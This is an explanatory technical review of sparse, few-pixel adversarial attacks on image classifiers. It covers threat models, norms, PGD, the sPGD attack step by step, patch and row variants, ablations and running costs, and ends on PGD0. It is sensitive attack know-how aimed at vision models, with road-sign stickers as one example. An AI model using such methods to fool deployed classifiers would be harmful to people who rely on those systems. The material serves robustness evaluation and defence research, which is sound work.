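# Sparse and geometry-aware gradient attacks, and how defended classifiers withstand them

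## Setting the threat model: what the attacker may change and how success is counted

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an input image that makes the classifier assign the wrong label. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points to earlier work on the same problem in spam filtering. In image recognition, most research concerns changes that are spread over the whole picture and too faint for a person to notice. A sparse attack instead alters a handful of pixels and may give each of them any colour. A geometry-aware attack uses the shape of the problem to choose its steps, for instance the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An attack can be both sparse and geometry-aware.

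Few-pixel changes have rough physical counterparts. Croce and Hein mention dirt on a windshield, and Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, mention broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on road signs. A sparse attack counts as small because it changes few pixels, but the changes are usually easy to see. In one of Croce and Hein's examples, the attack alters only 0.04% of the pixels, and they stand out clearly.

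A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and what counts as a success. A claim that a network is robust means little unless all three are stated.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

Write an image as $x$, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier returns one score $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. If $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

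$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; at 0.1 it is about 2.3.

Training differentiates this loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower it, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image. The resulting input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, so a 32 by 32 colour image gives 3,072 entries. A positive entry means that a slight increase in the corresponding value raises the loss.

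Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as a changed image $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ under some chosen distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one aims for a particular class.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the predicted class or the scores for all classes. A black-box attack should never beat the best white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information, but in practice it sometimes does. Computing the gradient also takes far less work than estimating it from outputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026),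 a paper on few-pixel attacks, counts a backward pass as two forward passes, whereas a black-box attacker would need thousands of queries to estimate the same 3,072 entries one at a time.

### Four ways to measure a change

Papers measure the size of $\delta$ with one of four norms. The table gives all four for two perturbations. The first changes two pixels of a colour image, raising red by 0.6 and lowering green by 0.3 in one pixel, and raising blue by 0.2 in the other. The second, in the last column, shifts every value of a 32 by 32 image by 8/255, a common budget in the literature.

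| Norm | Definition | Two-pixel change | Every value shifted by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of non-zero values | 3 | 3,072 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of absolute values | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 96.4 |
| $\ell_2$ | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7 | 1.74 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest absolute value | 0.6 | 0.031 |

(Strictly, $\ell_0$ is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged. Everyone calls it one anyway.)

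The two columns rank in opposite orders under $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$, which is why robustness to one kind of change is such weak evidence of robustness to the other. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of $\ell_2$ size √3, about 1.73, which is far larger than the budget of 0.5 used to train the $\ell_2$-robust networks that Zhong and Liu test.

The table hides an ambiguity in $\ell_0$. The example changes three colour values but only two pixels. Croce and Hein count pixels. For an image with $d$ pixels and three channels, their distance is

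$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}\left[\delta_{ij} \neq 0\right],$$

so a pixel counts once if any of its channels changes. Zhong and Liu follow the same rule. By contrast, *σ-zero* (2024), which introduces a gradient attack of that name, defines $\ell_0$ as the number of non-zero components. A count of 30 components can mean anything from 10 pixels to 30, so figures under the two conventions need converting before anyone compares them. From here on, the pixel budget $k$ is a number of pixels, and an attacker who changes a pixel may set all three of its channels freely within the range from 0 to 1.

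Typical budgets cover a small share of the image's pixels. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 20 is about 2% of them. ImagenNet photographs usually enter the network at 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Zhong and Liu allow 200 of these on a hundred-class subset, about 0.4%, and 600 on traffic signs resized to the same resolution, about 1.2%. The 2026 paper uses smaller budgets of 20, 50 and 100 pixels on ImageNet, and 5 or 10 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Because there is no agreed budget, a robustness figure means little unless its $k$ is reported.

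### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest number of changed pixels with which the attack makes the network err on $x$, and set it to zero if the network errs on the clean image. Over a test set $\mathcal{D}$, the robust accuracy at budget $k$ is then

$$\rho(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[d(x) > k\right].$$

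At $k = 0$ this is the ordinary, or clean, accuracy. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines attack success rate as one minus robust accuracy. Croce and Hein instead define it as the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the network to misclassify. In one of their experiments, they took 100 images from a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into nine groups, and the network classified 89 of them correctly. Their best attack, which could change up to 100 pixels, succeeded on 57 of those 89, a success rate of 64.0%. The network still classified 32 images correctly, so its robust accuracy was 32% and the success rate by the *AttackBench* definition was 68%. The gap between the two success rates widens as clean accuracy drops.

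In the same experiment, Croce and Hein ran two other attacks on this network at the same budget, with success rates of 49.4% and 39.3%. An evaluator who used only the weakest of the three would have reported a robust accuracy of 54% instead of 32%. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true figure, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Evaluators therefore run several attacks and count an input as broken if any of them breaks it.

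### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. (Descent is a misnomer here, since the attack climbs the loss.) For an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

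Each step moves every colour value by the step size $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The sign is enough because the $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each value separately, so moving one value doesn't reduce how far another can move. For a small step, the best choice is therefore to move each value as far as the step allows.

The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the nearest point of the allowed set. Here it does this by clipping each value to between $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ and $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$, where $x_i$ is the original value. Suppose a value starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection sets it back to 0.531.

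To test whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar loss values. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence concerns $\ell_\infty$ budgets and does not carry over to budgets that limit the number of changed pixels.

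### Why a pixel budget is harder to search

The $\ell_\infty$ set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed perturbations stays inside it, but the $\ell_0$ set is not. For a greyscale image with two pixels and a budget of one changed pixel, the allowed perturbations form a cross with one arm for each pixel. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the cross, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) changes two pixels and exceeds the budget. To get from one arm to the other within the budget, an attack has to either jump or pass through the centre, where the perturbation is zero and all its progress is lost.

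Projection onto the $\ell_0$ set is, perhaps surprisingly, easy. Croce and Hein derive it in closed form. Given a candidate image $y$, clip every value to the range from 0 to 1 and call the result $z^*$. Then compute a gain for each pixel, which is the squared distance from its candidate colour to its original colour, minus the squared distance from its candidate colour to its clipped colour:

$$g_i = \|y_i - x_i\|_2^2 - \|y_i - z^*_i\|_2^2.$$

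The attack uses a single sort to find the $k$ pixels with the largest gain, keeps their clipped values, and resets all other pixels to the original image.

This projection can stop a gradient attack from switching to a better pixel. In the two-pixel image, suppose the attack has already changed pixel A by 0.8, and the gradient now favours pixel B, which a step changes by 0.1. The projection compares the squared changes, 0.64 and 0.01, then keeps the change to A and undoes the change to B. The same happens at the next step. Even if B is by far the better pixel, it can replace A only if a single step makes its change larger than A's. Zhong and Liu report that PGD with this projection is very prone to getting trapped in local maxima. Their own attack, sPGD, avoids the comparison by optimising the choice of pixels separately from their colours.

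Exhaustive search quickly becomes infeasible as the number of changed pixels grows. Croce and Hein try each pixel at the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1. For single-pixel changes on CIFAR-10, this gives 8,192 images, which a network can process in moments. But there are about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels, even before choosing their colours, and the number of ways to choose 200 pixels out of 50,176 has 566 digits.

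The gradient is also less reliable here, because it describes how the loss responds to tiny changes and a sparse attack makes large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so that an attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. When one pixel with $C$ channels changes by $v$, the true change in the margin differs from the gradient's prediction by at most $\lambda C/2$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient varies as that pixel's colour changes. The bound grows with the square of the change, so it would be about a thousand times smaller for a pixel confined to shifts of 8/255.

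An $\ell_1$ budget is convex and tends to favour sparse solutions, but it does not enforce sparsity. For example, a budget of 12, which Zhong and Liu list for the $\ell_1$-trained networks in their comparison, permits a shift of about 0.004 in every one of an image's 3,072 values.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Cinà and colleagues sort gradient attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack takes $k$ as given and looks for the perturbation within it that does the most damage:

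$$\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k.$$

PGD and sPGD belong to this family. A minimum-norm attack, such as σ-zero, instead searches for the smallest $\|\delta\|_0$ that causes an error. In both cases the changed image must stay within the valid colour range.

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and so an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each $k$. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve because the curves of two networks can cross. When they varied the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. That result is for dense perturbations, and they say that no available benchmark covers sparse ones. If only one budget matters, though, a minimum-norm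 attack wastes effort by shrinking perturbations that already fit within it.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation trains the network as usual, but on the perturbed images. For few-pixel robustness, $S$ is the set of perturbations that change at most $k$ pixels. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ set and reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues examined this defence and accepted its claims, but cautioned that training only on $\ell_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

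If training could solve the inner problem exactly, a low final loss would guarantee robustness on the training images. In practice, PGD or another attack only approximates the solution, so a network may learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable at points the attack misses.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to errors that exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as the local gradient not usefully aligning with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. For example, a network with saturated output probabilities can return a gradient of zero, so PGD makes no progress and the evaluator records the image as robust.

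## Running sPGD step by step

sPGD stores the choice of pixels and their colours in separate variables, so a pixel no longer keeps its place in the budget merely because its colour has already moved far. Zhong, Huang and Liu introduced the attack for single pixels in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (2024). Zhong and Liu then extended it to patches, rows and other shapes, in a version that a journal accepted in November 2025. The description below follows that later version.

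### Splitting the perturbation in two

sPGD writes the perturbation as a product,

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The magnitude tensor $p$ has the same shape as the image and holds one colour change for every channel of every pixel. The mask $m$ has one entry per pixel, either 0 or 1, which applies to all of that pixel's channels. The attack then solves

$$\max_{p,\,m} L(\theta, x + p \odot m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x + p \le 1, \quad \|m\|_0 \le k.$$

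Here $p$ stores a colour change for every pixel, including those the mask leaves out. Only the changes at the $k$ pixels the mask selects reach the classifier, but the rest are kept and take effect if the mask later selects those pixels.

Each entry of $p$ must lie between $-x_{ij}$ and $1 - x_{ij}$, where $i$ is the pixel and $j$ the channel, independently of the other entries. This is a box constraint, like an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the sign steps of ordinary PGD work for $p$.

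The mask is harder, because a gradient step can't nudge a 0 a little way towards 1. sPGD therefore keeps a real number $\tilde m_i$ for each pixel, which can be thought of as the pixel's priority. To get the mask, the attack sets the $k$ pixels with the highest priorities to 1 and all others to 0:

$$m = \Pi_k\left(\sigma(\tilde m)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps each priority to a value between 0 and 1. Because it is increasing, it doesn't change which pixels rank highest, but it does affect the gradients. The projection always selects exactly $k$ pixels, even when fewer would be enough.

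### The two updates

In each iteration the attack computes the gradient of the loss once, at the current sparse image:

$$G = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + p \odot m).$$

$G$ has an entry for every colour value, including those in pixels that the mask currently leaves out. Both updates use it.

The colour update is a PGD step with a clip at the end:

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(p + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_p),\; -x,\; 1 - x\right).$$

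The next subsection derives the two choices for $g_p$. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.25, four steps move a colour value across its full range.

The priority update is a gradient step of fixed length $\beta$:

$$\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta \,\frac{g_{\tilde m}}{\|g_{\tilde m}\|_2}.$$

To find $g_{\tilde m}$, start with the mask. If $m_i$ rises by a small amount, each channel of pixel $i$ changes by $p_{ij}$ times that amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $m_i$ is $\sum_j G_{ij}\, p_{ij}$. The chain rule then calls for the derivative of the projection, which is no help: it is zero wherever the ranking stays the same and undefined where the ranking changes. Zhong and Liu drop the projection at this point and differentiate only the sigmoid, which gives

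$$g_{\tilde m, i} = \sigma'(\tilde m_i) \sum_j G_{ij}\, p_{ij}.$$

For a pixel outside the mask, the sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched the pixel on with its stored colour. For a pixel already in the mask, it estimates how much the loss would fall if the attack switched it off. In both cases, a large positive value suggests that the pixel should be in the mask. The estimate is linear, so like any gradient-based estimate, it is less reliable for large colour changes.

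The default $\beta$ is $0.25\sqrt{hw}$ for an image of height $h$ and width $w$, which is 8 on CIFAR-10 and 56 on a 224 by 224 image. Scaling by $\sqrt{hw}$ keeps the root-mean-square move per pixel at 0.25 at any resolution.

Because the priority update divides the gradient by its length, even a gradient that is only rounding noise would produce a full-length step. The gradient can become that small when the priorities have grown large, because the sigmoid is then almost flat. Its slope is 0.25 at a priority of 0, about 0.007 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. The attack therefore skips the priority update whenever the gradient's length falls below $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

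### Projected and unprojected gradients

Since $\delta_{ij} = p_{ij} m_i$, the exact derivative of the loss with respect to a stored colour is

$$g_{p,ij} = G_{ij}\, m_i.$$

This is the projected gradient, which is zero outside the mask, so only the chosen pixels change colour. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 20$, at most 60 of the 3,072 entries of $p$ change in each iteration.

The unprojected gradient puts the sigmoid in the place of the binary mask:

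$$\tilde g_{p,ij} = G_{ij}\, \sigma(\tilde m_i).$$

Zhong and Liu took the idea from neural network pruning, where some methods score every weight using the whole network instead of only the part that remains after pruning.

With the unprojected gradient, every colour value in the image moves by $\alpha$ in the direction of its own entry of $G$, regardless of the pixel's priority. The factor $\sigma(\tilde m_i)$ doesn't change the move because it is always positive and the colour update uses only the gradient's sign. From the same starting point, the two variants therefore move the chosen pixels identically and differ only in what they do to the hidden ones.

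Those hidden colours matter because the priority update multiplies $G$ by $p$. If brightening a pixel outside the mask would greatly help the attack, but its stored change darkens it, the product is negative and the pixel's priority falls. With the projected gradient, nothing corrects the stored colour while the pixel is outside the mask, so a useful pixel can stay there just because its stored colour is wrong. With the unprojected gradient, the stored colour follows $G$, and the product turns positive after a few steps.

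The unprojected gradient has two drawbacks. The attack adjusts the hidden colours using gradients taken at an image in which those pixels are unchanged, but a pixel that then enters the mask may jump by most of the colour range. A pixel that leaves the mask also loses the colour that suited it, because its stored value keeps changing. With the projected gradient, the pixel would return with that colour intact. Zhong and Liu describe the projected gradient as better at exploitation and the unprojected one as better at exploration.

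In their measurements, neither variant is always stronger. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 10 pixels, the projected variant reduces robust accuracy to 0.5% and the unprojected one to 7.7%. At 15 pixels, both reduce it to zero. At 20 pixels, on four networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the projected variant leaves between 9.0% and 9.9% and the unprojected one between 14.6% and 15.8%. The unprojected variant is stronger on three of the four networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, but by no more than 1.5 points. An evaluator with time for only one run would do better with the projected gradient in most of these cases, but it makes sense to run both if there is time.

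### When the attack redraws the mask

The mask changes only when a pixel outside it gets a higher priority than one inside, and most priority updates are too small to cause this. The colour update keeps aligning the stored colours of the pixels inside with the gradient, so the product of the two is often positive for these pixels. Their priorities therefore tend to rise, which widens the gap. The attack can end up refining the colours of $k$ badly chosen pixels.

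sPGD deals with this bluntly. If the classifier still gives the right answer and the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, the attack replaces every priority with a new random value. It leaves $p$ alone, so the search over positions starts afresh with the colours it has built up so far. The same rule rescues a run whose priorities have become so large that the attack skips their update, since the mask then stays the same too.

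At the default step size, three iterations are enough to move a colour by three quarters of its full range. A three-iteration wait before each redraw is also short enough that a run of 10,000 iterations has room for about 3,300 redraws.

### Two iterations on a nine-pixel image

This example uses a 3 by 3 greyscale image in which every pixel is 0.5, so each entry of $p$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Let $k = 2$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.25\sqrt{9} = 0.75$. The gradients are invented and, to keep the arithmetic short, are zero except at the top-left, centre and bottom-right pixels. The other six pixels have a priority of −1 throughout. The table shows the unprojected variant.

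| | Top-left | Centre | Bottom-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting priority $\tilde m$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Starting colour change $p$ | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Iteration 1: gradient $G$ | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Iteration 1: priority gradient $g_{\tilde m}$ | 0.128 | 0.010 | −0.074 |
| Iteration 1: new priority | 1.45 | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| Iteration 1: new colour change | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Iteration 2: gradient $G$ | 0.2 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
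| Iteration 2: priority gradient $g_{\tilde m}$ | 0.015 | −0.107 | 0.112 |
| Iteration 2: new priority | 1.52 | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| Iteration 2: new colour change | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At the start, the top-left and centre pixels have the two highest priorities, so they form the mask. The bottom-right pixel has the largest gradient, but its stored change has the wrong sign. Its priority gradient is $3.0 \times (-0.10) \times 0.248 = -0.074$, where 0.248 is the slope of the sigmoid at 0.20.

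The three priority gradients form a vector of length 0.149. The attack scales it to length 0.75, multiplying each entry by about 5. The bottom-right priority drops by 0.37, and the mask does not change. The colour update adds 0.25 to all three stored changes. This would bring the top-left change to 0.55, so the attack clips it to 0.50. The bottom-right change, still hidden, goes from −0.10 to 0.15.

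That correction affects the mask in the second iteration. The bottom-right priority gradient is now $3.0 \times 0.15 \times 0.248 = 0.112$. The gradient at the centre pixel has turned negative while its stored change is positive, so its priority gradient is −0.107. After scaling, the bottom-right priority rises by 0.54 to 0.36 and the centre priority falls by 0.52 to −0.07. The bottom-right pixel takes the second place in the mask and appears in the image with the value 0.9, while the centre pixel returns to 0.5. The attack never compares the sizes of the two changes, so the bottom-right pixel can replace the centre pixel without having a larger change.

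The projected variant would not have made this swap. After the first iteration, the classifier receives the same image, so the second gradient is also the same. But the bottom-right change is still −0.10, and the pixel's priority falls again, to −0.60. The centre priority falls to −0.16, which is still the second highest. The mask has now stayed the same twice, and a third time would trigger a redraw.

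### Patches, rows and other shapes

A sticker covers a connected area. For such cases, Zhong and Liu limit the number of pixel groups instead of the number of pixels. A group might be a row, a column, a square patch or any other fixed pattern. The group $\ell_0$ norm of a perturbation is the smallest number of groups that together cover all the changed pixels.

Computing that smallest number is difficult when groups overlap. sPGD avoids the problem by moving the mask up a level. A binary group mask $v$ has one entry for each position where the pattern could go, and the attack allows at most $\epsilon$ ones in it. For an $r$ by $r$ pattern there are $(h - r + 1)(w - r + 1)$ positions, which makes 900 for a 3 by 3 patch on CIFAR-10. The group mask determines the pixel mask through

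$$m = \min\left(\mathrm{TConv}(v, K),\, 1\right).$$

Here $K$ is a small grid of zeros and ones that defines the pattern. The transposed convolution, TConv, places a copy of $K$ at every selected position and adds the copies together. Where copies overlap, the sum can exceed 1, so the minimum caps it at 1.

The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Each position has a continuous priority, the projection keeps the $\epsilon$ positions with the highest priorities, and the same sign steps update the colours. To compute the gradient of a position's priority, the attack sums the mask gradients of all the pixels the pattern covers there and multiplies the sum by the slope of the sigmoid. The attack reduces to the original when the pattern is a single pixel, and it perturbs rows when the pattern is as wide as the image.

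Counting the ones in $v$ can overstate the true number of groups. For example, in a strip of five changed pixels, where each group is three neighbouring pixels, the first and last groups cover the whole strip, but the attack may select all three possible groups and count three. The count is never too low, so an attack that keeps it within $\epsilon$ never exceeds the true budget, though it may not use all of it. In simulations with patches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the true count was on average more than 95% of the attack's count when the budget was below five groups.

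The table gives robust accuracy in percent for undefended networks, whose clean accuracy is 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 83.0% on ImageNet-100. LOAP is an earlier white-box attack that places a single type of patch. Sparse-RS is a black-box random search that Zhong and Liu adapted to these shapes.

| Allowed change | Most pixels changed | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | LOAP | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
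| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0 | 1.3 | – | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2 | 8.0 | – | 54.8 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 13.0 |

For these shapes, the projected variant is the stronger attack in every case. The gap can be very large on a network trained against the same shape. With two 10 by 10 patches on ImageNet-100, the projected variant reduces such a network's accuracy to 35.8%, compared with 73.2% for the unprojected one.

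Zhong and Liu also limit how much each colour may change, which produces a faint watermark instead of a bright sticker. A 60 by 60 letter "A" covers 1,747 pixels, and with shifts of at most 8/255, the projected variant still reduces the undefended ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 3.8%. An 18 by 18 circle of 208 pixels reduces accuracy to 47.2% under the same limit and to 9.0% when the limit rises to 64/255. Changing more pixels can therefore partly make up for smaller shifts, and vice versa.

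sPGD can also attack models that aren't classifiers, because its updates work with any differentiable loss in place of $L$. Zhong and Liu attacked YOLOv8-M, a network that finds objects in photographs, on 640 by 640 images. Its detection score (a mean average precision, where higher is better) fell from 55.1 to 15.5 when the attack could change 1,600 pixels, about 0.4% of the image, and to 6.6 with twice as many. Grouping the 1,600 pixels into a hundred 4 by 4 patches lowered the score only to 40.1, which they explain by noting that scattered pixels can reach many objects at once. With scattered pixels, sPGD did only slightly better than Sparse-RS, which lowered the score to 17.1, and SAIF, an earlier attack that also separates colours from positions, which lowered it to 15.8. Its advantage was larger with patches, where Sparse-RS lowered the score only to 47.1.

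### What each part contributes

To see which components make the attack effective, Zhong and Liu built the projected variant one component at a time. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_1$ perturbations, which has 76.2% clean accuracy, and allowed changes to at most 20 pixels per image.

| Version of the attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD with the pixel projection, no restarts | 49.4 |
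| Adding the split into $p$ and $m$ | 58.0 |
| Adding continuous priorities | 33.9 |
| Adding random redraws of the mask | 18.1 |

Separating positions from colours weakens the attack by 8.6 points on its own. The split is useful only with a workable way to search over positions. The continuous priorities provide one, and adding them gains 24.1 points over the split alone. Redrawing the mask adds another 15.8 points, which is a large gain for such a crude method and suggests that gradient steps on the priorities still often get stuck. The experiment covers only one network and only the projected variant. The unprojected variant may depend less on redraws, because its gradient already gives hidden pixels a way into the mask.

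The settings matter far less than the components, at least for single pixels. On the same network, robust accuracy stays between 18.1% and 19.6% as $\alpha$ varies from 1/16 to 1, and between 18.1% and 21.0% as $\beta$ varies from $\sqrt{hw}/16$ to $\sqrt{hw}$. Varying the wait before a redraw from one to ten iterations changes it by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing the mask is important, but the exact timing matters little.

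This tolerance disappears for patches. Zhong and Liu ran the projected variant with one 5 by 5 patch against a CIFAR-10 network trained on few-pixel perturbations. They measured a robust accuracy of 26.7% with a step size of $\alpha = 0.0125$ and 58.1% with $\alpha = 0.25$, the default for single pixels. An evaluator who used the default for patches would therefore report more than twice the robust accuracy found with the smaller step size. The number of iterations before a redraw also matters. Robust accuracy was 36.1% with three iterations, 26.7% with 50 and 33.7% with 150.

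Zhong and Liu write that both step sizes and the wait should be smaller for structured perturbations. Their results support this only for the step sizes. The wait that worked best in their test, and the one they adopt, is 50 iterations, compared with three for single pixels. A longer wait also fits their reasoning better, since they say structured attacks need more exploitation and fewer random jumps.

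### Default settings

| Setting | Single pixels | Patches and other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour step $\alpha$ | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Priority step $\beta$ | $0.25\sqrt{hw}$ | $0.0125\sqrt{hw}$ |
| Iterations without a mask change before a redraw | 3 | 50 |

When colour changes have a separate limit, as with the watermarks, the attack multiplies $\alpha$ by that limit. A full evaluation runs for up to 10,000 iterations per image and stops early if the attack succeeds. The attack is untargeted and uses the cross-entropy loss.

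Zhong and Liu also tried adaptive step sizes, momentum and a loss built from ratios of logit differences, all of which help attacks with dense perturbations. None improved the results under a pixel budget. Targeted runs did not help either. For the same total number of backward passes, one long untargeted run was stronger than several shorter runs aimed at particular classes.

The code published with *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* runs the two gradient variants separately, through the options "projected" and "unprojected". Its example commands for CIFAR-10 run the attack on all 10,000 test images, in batches of 500 with a budget of 20. Those for ImageNet-100 use only 500 images, in batches of 64 with a budget of 200, so a difference of one percentage point on that dataset is five images.

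### Running cost

On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, the projected variant needed 42 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 20, or about 2.5 seconds per image. The unprojected variant needed 45 minutes. In the same test, Sparse-RS took 59 minutes, SAIF 122, and PGD with the pixel projection 750. PGD took so long partly because Zhong and Liu gave it five restarts and added runs aimed at nine different classes. They had trained the network in this test to resist sPGD. The projected variant failed on about 85% of the images, so most runs went on for the full 10,000 iterations, and attacking a weaker network would take much less time.

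When the attack succeeds, it usually does so long before that. Zhong and Liu counted the iterations up to the first success on three networks.

| Network trained against | sPGD: mean iterations | sPGD: images broken or already wrong (%) | Sparse-RS: mean iterations | Sparse-RS: images broken or already wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ perturbations | 274 | 90.9 | 691 | 91.5 |
| $\ell_1$ perturbations | 380 | 81.2 | 1,157 | 75.0 |
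| few-pixel perturbations from sPGD | 568 | 18.3 | 1,643 | 38.2 |

The means in the last row are hard to compare because each covers only the images that its attack broke. On this network, Sparse-RS broke many images that sPGD never did. If those images are harder to break, they raise the Sparse-RS mean and make sPGD look faster than it is.

An sPGD iteration also takes more work than a Sparse-RS iteration, because it needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, the 274 sPGD iterations in the first row equal 822 forward passes, slightly more than the 691 of Sparse-RS. In the second row the totals are almost equal, at 1,140 for sPGD and 1,157 for Sparse-RS. sPGD compares better on measured running time, presumably because Sparse-RS spends time on work outside the network. So on CIFAR-10, the case for sPGD as the more efficient attack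 depends on its running time and its results in short runs. With fewer than about 1,000 iterations, it breaks clearly more images than Sparse-RS on every network in the comparison except the one trained against sPGD itself. Its strength in short runs also makes it usable inside a training loop, where each batch of images gets only 20 iterations.

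## Choosing another gradient attack for few-pixel changes

sPGD handles the $\ell_0$ constraint by keeping the choice of pixels apart from their colours. Other gradient attacks project onto the constraint (PGD0), replace it with a smooth penalty (σ-zero), or swap it for a bound on the $\ell_1$ norm ($\ell_1$-APGD). Two more, GSE and ATOS, also favour changed pixels that lie next to each other. Only some of these attacks accept a pixel budget, and they fail on different networks.

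### PGD0: change everything, then keep the largest changes

PGD0, from Croce and Hein, moves every colour value in each iteration and then applies their pixel projection $P_k$:

$$z = x^t + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = P_k(z).$$

Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm makes $\eta$ the total movement, which the colour values share in proportion to their gradients.

To see how the attack can lock on to a poor pixel, take two greyscale pixels, A and B, that both start at 0.5, with a budget of one changed pixel. Suppose that changing A by $a$ and B by $b$ raises the loss by

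$$1.2a - 1.2a^2 + 0.8b + 2.4b^2.$$

Turning B white raises the loss by 1.0, while changing A adds at most 0.3. But A has the larger gradient at the start, because B's effect builds up only as its colour changes. The table shows PGD0 with $\eta = 0.2$.

| Iteration | Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Change to A after the step | Change to B after the step | Pixel kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.120 | 0.080 | A |
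| 2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.227 | 0.093 | A |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.317 | 0.110 | A |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.388 | 0.129 | A |

From the third iteration, the gradient is larger for B than for A, but the projection resets B every time, so B's change never accumulates. As A approaches 0.5, the gradient for A vanishes and B receives almost the whole step. That step is only 0.2, so the projection still keeps A's change instead of B's, and the loss never rises by more than 0.3.

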